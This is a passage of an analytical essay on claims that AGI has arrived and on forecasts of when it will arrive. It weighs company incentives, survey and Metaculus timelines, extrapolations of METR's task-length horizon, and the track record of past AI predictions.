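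Outsiders also depend on companies for basic facts. They can check a published proof by an unreleased model, but not how the model produced it. Even published figures can change. TNW reports that a Fortune reporter compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found five altered numbers. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back, while a rival Anthropic model's score on a mathematics benchmark fell by nearly ten points. These may have been honest corrections, but people who read the page at different times would have reached different conclusions.

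Most of the people who announce AGI also stand to profit from it. Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. His post also promised a large new supply of them, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). TechSpot (2026) points out that the post was his second declaration of AGI that year. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that companies have made AGI central to their pitch to investors. Altman's remark about scientists came at an event where OpenAI announced partnerships with an Emirati technology company and Abu Dhabi's state oil producer.

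Some of what the companies say does not obviously help their sales. On the day of Huang's post, for example, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human*, suspects that warnings of danger and boasts of superiority are part of the same marketing strategy. Sceptics have interests too. ARC Prize is planning its next benchmark, and Goertzel and Bach have spent years arguing for their own ideas of what AGI should be.

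When someone has an interest in a claim, that is a good reason to give more weight to tests that others designed and ran, though it doesn't make the claim false. ARC Prize tested Astra on private games and published the lower score alongside the higher one. The best evidence for Altman's claim is OpenAI's mathematical results, but outsiders can't run such tests on the unreleased model that produced them.

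## When do forecasters expect it, and how far can they be trusted?

Brockman and Huang have announced that AGI has arrived, but most people who publish forecasts still expect it in the future. Their dates run from 2027 to the middle of the century, and one group of researchers put a closely related event at 2098. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast machines will improve, and partly because they are answering different questions.

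### The current forecasts

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its latest results are in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, but the respondents had answered in December 2024, so they had not seen most of the progress described in earlier sections. About 10 per cent of the people invited replied. AI Impacts thinks staff at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

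The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel that includes AI scientists, economists and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* covers a round of forecasts from April and May 2026. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two relevant questions. The easier one requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a short typed imitation game, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The harder one's requirements include passing a two-hour imitation game and assembling a complicated model car.

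The AI Futures Project's latest date for an intelligence explosion is 2027, going by the title of its November 2026 update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that Hassabis said in an October interview that he expects AGI in two to three years. Earlier in the year he had said three to five.

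| Forecaster | Who answered, and when | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | The same survey | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |
| LEAP | Experts, April–May 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
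| LEAP | Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus | About 1,800 people, July 2026 | The easier set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | About 1,900 people, July 2026 | The harder set, with the model car | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | Its own staff, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 |

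The dates from the surveys and Metaculus are those by which each group as a whole gives the event an even chance. LEAP's date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median panellist gave only an 80 per cent chance. The overall chance therefore reaches 50 per cent only when the conditional chance reaches about five-eighths (50 ÷ 80), so LEAP's experts in effect expect AGI somewhat later than 2050.

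People at AI companies tend to give earlier dates. Tao Lin of Anthropic, speaking for himself and not the company, expects systems at least as good as the best human expert in almost every field by about the end of 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*. Amodei expects the turning point in 2026 or 2027, according to 程 (2026) in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, a Chinese report on the Hassabis interview. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has left Google, still thinks superintelligence could take five to ten years.

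### How much of the spread comes from definitions?

The two Metaculus dates are four years apart, although many of the same forecasters probably answered both questions. Frontier models can surely pass most of the easier tests already, so the 2028 date may partly reflect doubt that anyone will run those tests under the exact conditions the question requires.

Wording has a much larger effect in the AI Impacts surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task could also do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. It was 69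 years later, though no individual gave both answers, because AI Impacts put the two questions to different participants.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the researchers who ran the survey as saying they did not know why the answers to the two questions differed. They thought the difference would seem to be a framing effect if both questions refer to the same event. Mowshowitz suggests that respondents may have expected people to bar machines from at least one job. But the question asked what would be feasible, not what employers or governments would accept, so his explanation works only if many respondents ignored that instruction.

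The order of the questions is a more likely cause. People in the occupations group first had to give dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, and name one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Somebody who has just imagined the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than somebody thinking about "every task" in general. The gap between the two wordings was still 56 years in the latest round, so the forecasts can't be relied on to identify the right decade.

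Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement, because people also give very different answers to the same question. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and staff at Anthropic, where the researchers themselves work, whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Among the public, 39 per cent said yes, compared with 91 per cent of the staff. The staff may know more about unreleased models, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company.

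Hassabis's definition of AGI includes Einstein's creativity, so it is more demanding than either set of Metaculus tests in everything except handling objects. Yet he gives an earlier date than Metaculus does for its harder question. Differences in definition can't explain this, because they would make his date later. He and the LEAP experts must therefore disagree about the pace of progress.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. About 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, 24 per cent expected it within two years, and 19 per cent in three to five. Yet 52 per cent thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least 18 per cent of the researchers must think a breakthrough is needed and also believe that AGI already exists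 or will within five years. Hardly anyone can forecast breakthroughs, so these researchers' dates are little more than guesses, unless they expect machines to help find the breakthrough.

Some apparent changes of mind also come from confusing the most likely single year for an event (the mode) with the year by which it has an even chance of happening (the median), which can be much later. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a probability of 20 per cent, 2028 15, 2029 10 and 2030 8, and spreads the rest over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030, when the total first passes 50 per cent. *Introducing AI 2027* explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year for an intelligence explosion and that his median was already 2028. Other members of the team had medians from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines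 forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing its old most likely year with its new median.

### Extrapolating METR's time horizon

Many of the earlier dates rely on one trend. METR times skilled people on a collection of more than a hundred software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which the curve predicts success half the time. Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C.*, quotes METR's definition in full. The curve has roughly this form:

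chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In May 2026 METR put the 50 per cent horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the model's 80 per cent horizon as 4 hours. If we take the first figure as exactly 16 hours, the two fit a curve with b equal to 1, since 1 ÷ (1 + 4/16) is 0.8. On that curve the model would reach 99 per cent reliability only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes or less.

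A working month is about 167 hours, and a working year about 2,000. Getting from 16 hours to a month takes log₂(167 ÷ 16), or about 3.4, doublings. METR estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The AI Futures Project now uses four to four and a half months, partly because newer models have continued the faster trend that began in 2024.

| Length of task | Doublings from 16 hours | At four months a doubling | At seven months a doubling |
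|---|---|---|---|
| A working month | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| A working year | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |

If we count from May 2026, a model would have an even chance of completing a month's work by mid-2027 at the faster rate, or by spring 2028 at the slower one. For a year's work, the dates are autumn 2028 and mid-2030. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

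This calculation is easy to overinterpret. Its starting point is at the limit of what METR can measure, and METR says that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. The true figure for that model may be higher, and nobody has tested whether the trend continues at the lengths we are extrapolating to.

An even chance of success is also too low for most work. An employer who wanted 80 per cent reliability would have to start from tasks of 4 hours, which adds two doublings, or eight months at the faster rate. For 99 per cent reliability, the same curve adds between six and seven doublings, so models would be a little over three years from doing a month's work, instead of 14 months. Lower reliability matters less when mistakes are easy to detect, since an employer can run the model again.

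Naam mainly objects that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work, because a program has to be able to mark the result. He compares METR's trend with figures that Google and OpenAI have published about tasks their own staff give to AI. At 80 per cent success, models managed tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. He calculates that estimates based on METR's trend are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of this gap is unsurprising, because METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled programmers, and an expert who already knows the code may be up to ten times as fast.

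A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if each takes four months, real work would be only 20 months behind the benchmark. Naam anticipates this reply and says that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the trend from June to October 2026. If this continues, the delay will keep getting longer. But a few months of data can't establish a trend, and researchers probably give models harder and vaguer work as they improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam has good evidence that the benchmark exaggerates what companies can now delegate, but weaker evidence about the future growth rate.

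The trend is even less informative about innovation. METR needs to know how long each task takes a person, which nobody can measure for a problem that no person has solved. Mathematicians worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for decades, and OpenAI's agents finished in under four days, but it would be wrong to credit them with a time horizon of decades when models still fail at some short office tasks. A model could also become able to do a year of ordinary programming without ever coming up with a question worth studying.

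Forecasters who use METR's trend also have to decide how long a horizon a milestone requires. In early 2026, Kokotajlo reduced the 80 per cent horizon he thought full automation of coding would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months a doubling, this change brought the milestone forward by about six months. His group admits that the trend has flaws but considers it the best single piece of evidence about when machines will automate coding.

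Growth this fast cannot go on indefinitely. Twyman cites the podcaster Rob Wiblin's calculation that Anthropic's revenue would equal the output of the whole world economy in early 2028 if it kept growing at its recent rate. Wiblin used it to show where naive extrapolation fails. A task horizon has no such obvious limit, so we can't tell from arithmetic alone when its growth will slow.

### How past forecasts turned out

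In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. That deadline passed more than forty years ago, and machines still can't. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which is soon enough to excite people, though the forecaster is unlikely to face questions about it for years. The experts' predictions looked much like both non-experts' predictions and older ones that had already failed.

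Surveys of researchers avoid relying on the most outspoken people, but survey answers have not been stable either. Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013 (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025), and Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2019 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The other rows in the table come from AI Impacts.

| Survey taken | Even chance of human-level machines by | Years ahead |
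|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 2040–2050 | About 27 to 38 |
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The definitions differ between research groups, so small differences between rows mean little. The 13-year fall between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is much larger, and ChatGPT came out between them. Forecasts should change with new information, but a good forecaster should be about as likely to make a date later as earlier. The AI Impacts dates have become earlier in every round. This suggests that the respondents reacted too slowly, and if they still do, 2042 is too late. The most recent forecast is also 18 years ahead, which is within the range that Armstrong and Sotala consider suspicious.

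Recent panels have made the same kind of error on questions with definite answers. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9 per cent. It happened in July 2025. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that AI100, an international panel of experts that reviews AI every five years, concluded that few people had predicted where the field would be in 2026.

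These failures are a reason to expect earlier dates, but a panel can underestimate benchmark scores without underestimating intelligence. It could predict exam scores that are too low and still be right that machines will take decades to outdo professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The forecasters who expected faster progress than most have a mixed record too. Kokotajlo did well in a 2021 blog post on the next five years of AI, where he predicted, more than a year before ChatGPT, that models would reason step by step. In early 2026 he and his colleagues graded the 2025 predictions in their scenario *AI 2027*. They found that measurable progress had been roughly 65 per cent as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, two years of events in the scenario would take about three.

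Later evidence is mixed. By Naam's figures, the scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100. METR investigated progress inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this is several months ahead of the scenario. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who publishes his forecasts, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

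METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. The cause matters for predictions of an intelligence explosion, because a company can't keep doubling its spending forever. Outsiders will find the question hard to settle because Anthropic required METR to remove some of the most important evidence from the published report.

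### Are forecasts of innovation worse?

In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. A year earlier, a program had proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. If that theorem counts as important, Simon and Newell were off by about as many years on proving something new as on playing a known game well.

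Researchers in the recent surveys were pessimistic about both kinds of progress, but much more so about innovation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to outperform people at translating languages by 2024 and at writing school essays by 2026. Language models could write a decent school essay by the end of 2022, so that forecast was only about three or four years too late. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave machines an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, but coding agents could do this well before then.

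The same researchers' forecasts for mathematics were much further off. VentureBeat reports that in 2023 they expected machines to take 22 years (until 2045) to prove theorems publishable in top journals, and 27 years (until 2050) to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof stands, a machine solved such a problem 24 years early. It is less certain that machines have met the forecast for publishable theorems, because the full question also required the machine to come up with the theorems itself, and nobody has shown that one does this routinely.

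LEAP's experts made a similar mistake much more recently. They gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That is roughly 4 per cent a year if spread evenly over about 15 years, yet the event seems to have happened almost at once. A single unlikely event doesn't discredit a forecast, but another may have followed. In late November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, also a prize problem, in Lean. Outside mathematicians will have to check that the Lean statement matches the hypothesis, as they did for OpenAI's results, before anyone relies on the proof.

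All of these examples of innovation come from mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. On everyday work, by contrast, at least the most ambitious forecasts expected too much progress. *AI 2027* predicted that agents would by now handle much longer tasks than Google and OpenAI can delegate to them. Forecasters seem to have assumed that machines would progress from work that people find easy to work that people find hard, so they were surprised when a model solved a famous problem before it could reliably complete an afternoon's ordinary programming.

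There is almost no record for innovation that depends on experiments or on choosing the question. Most of Sacher and colleagues' public sample do not expect a machine to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but nearly all of the Anthropic staff do. The mathematical results should make us less confident in the public's view, but they support the staff's view less than it may seem, because testing even an excellent idea in biology still requires waiting for cells to grow.
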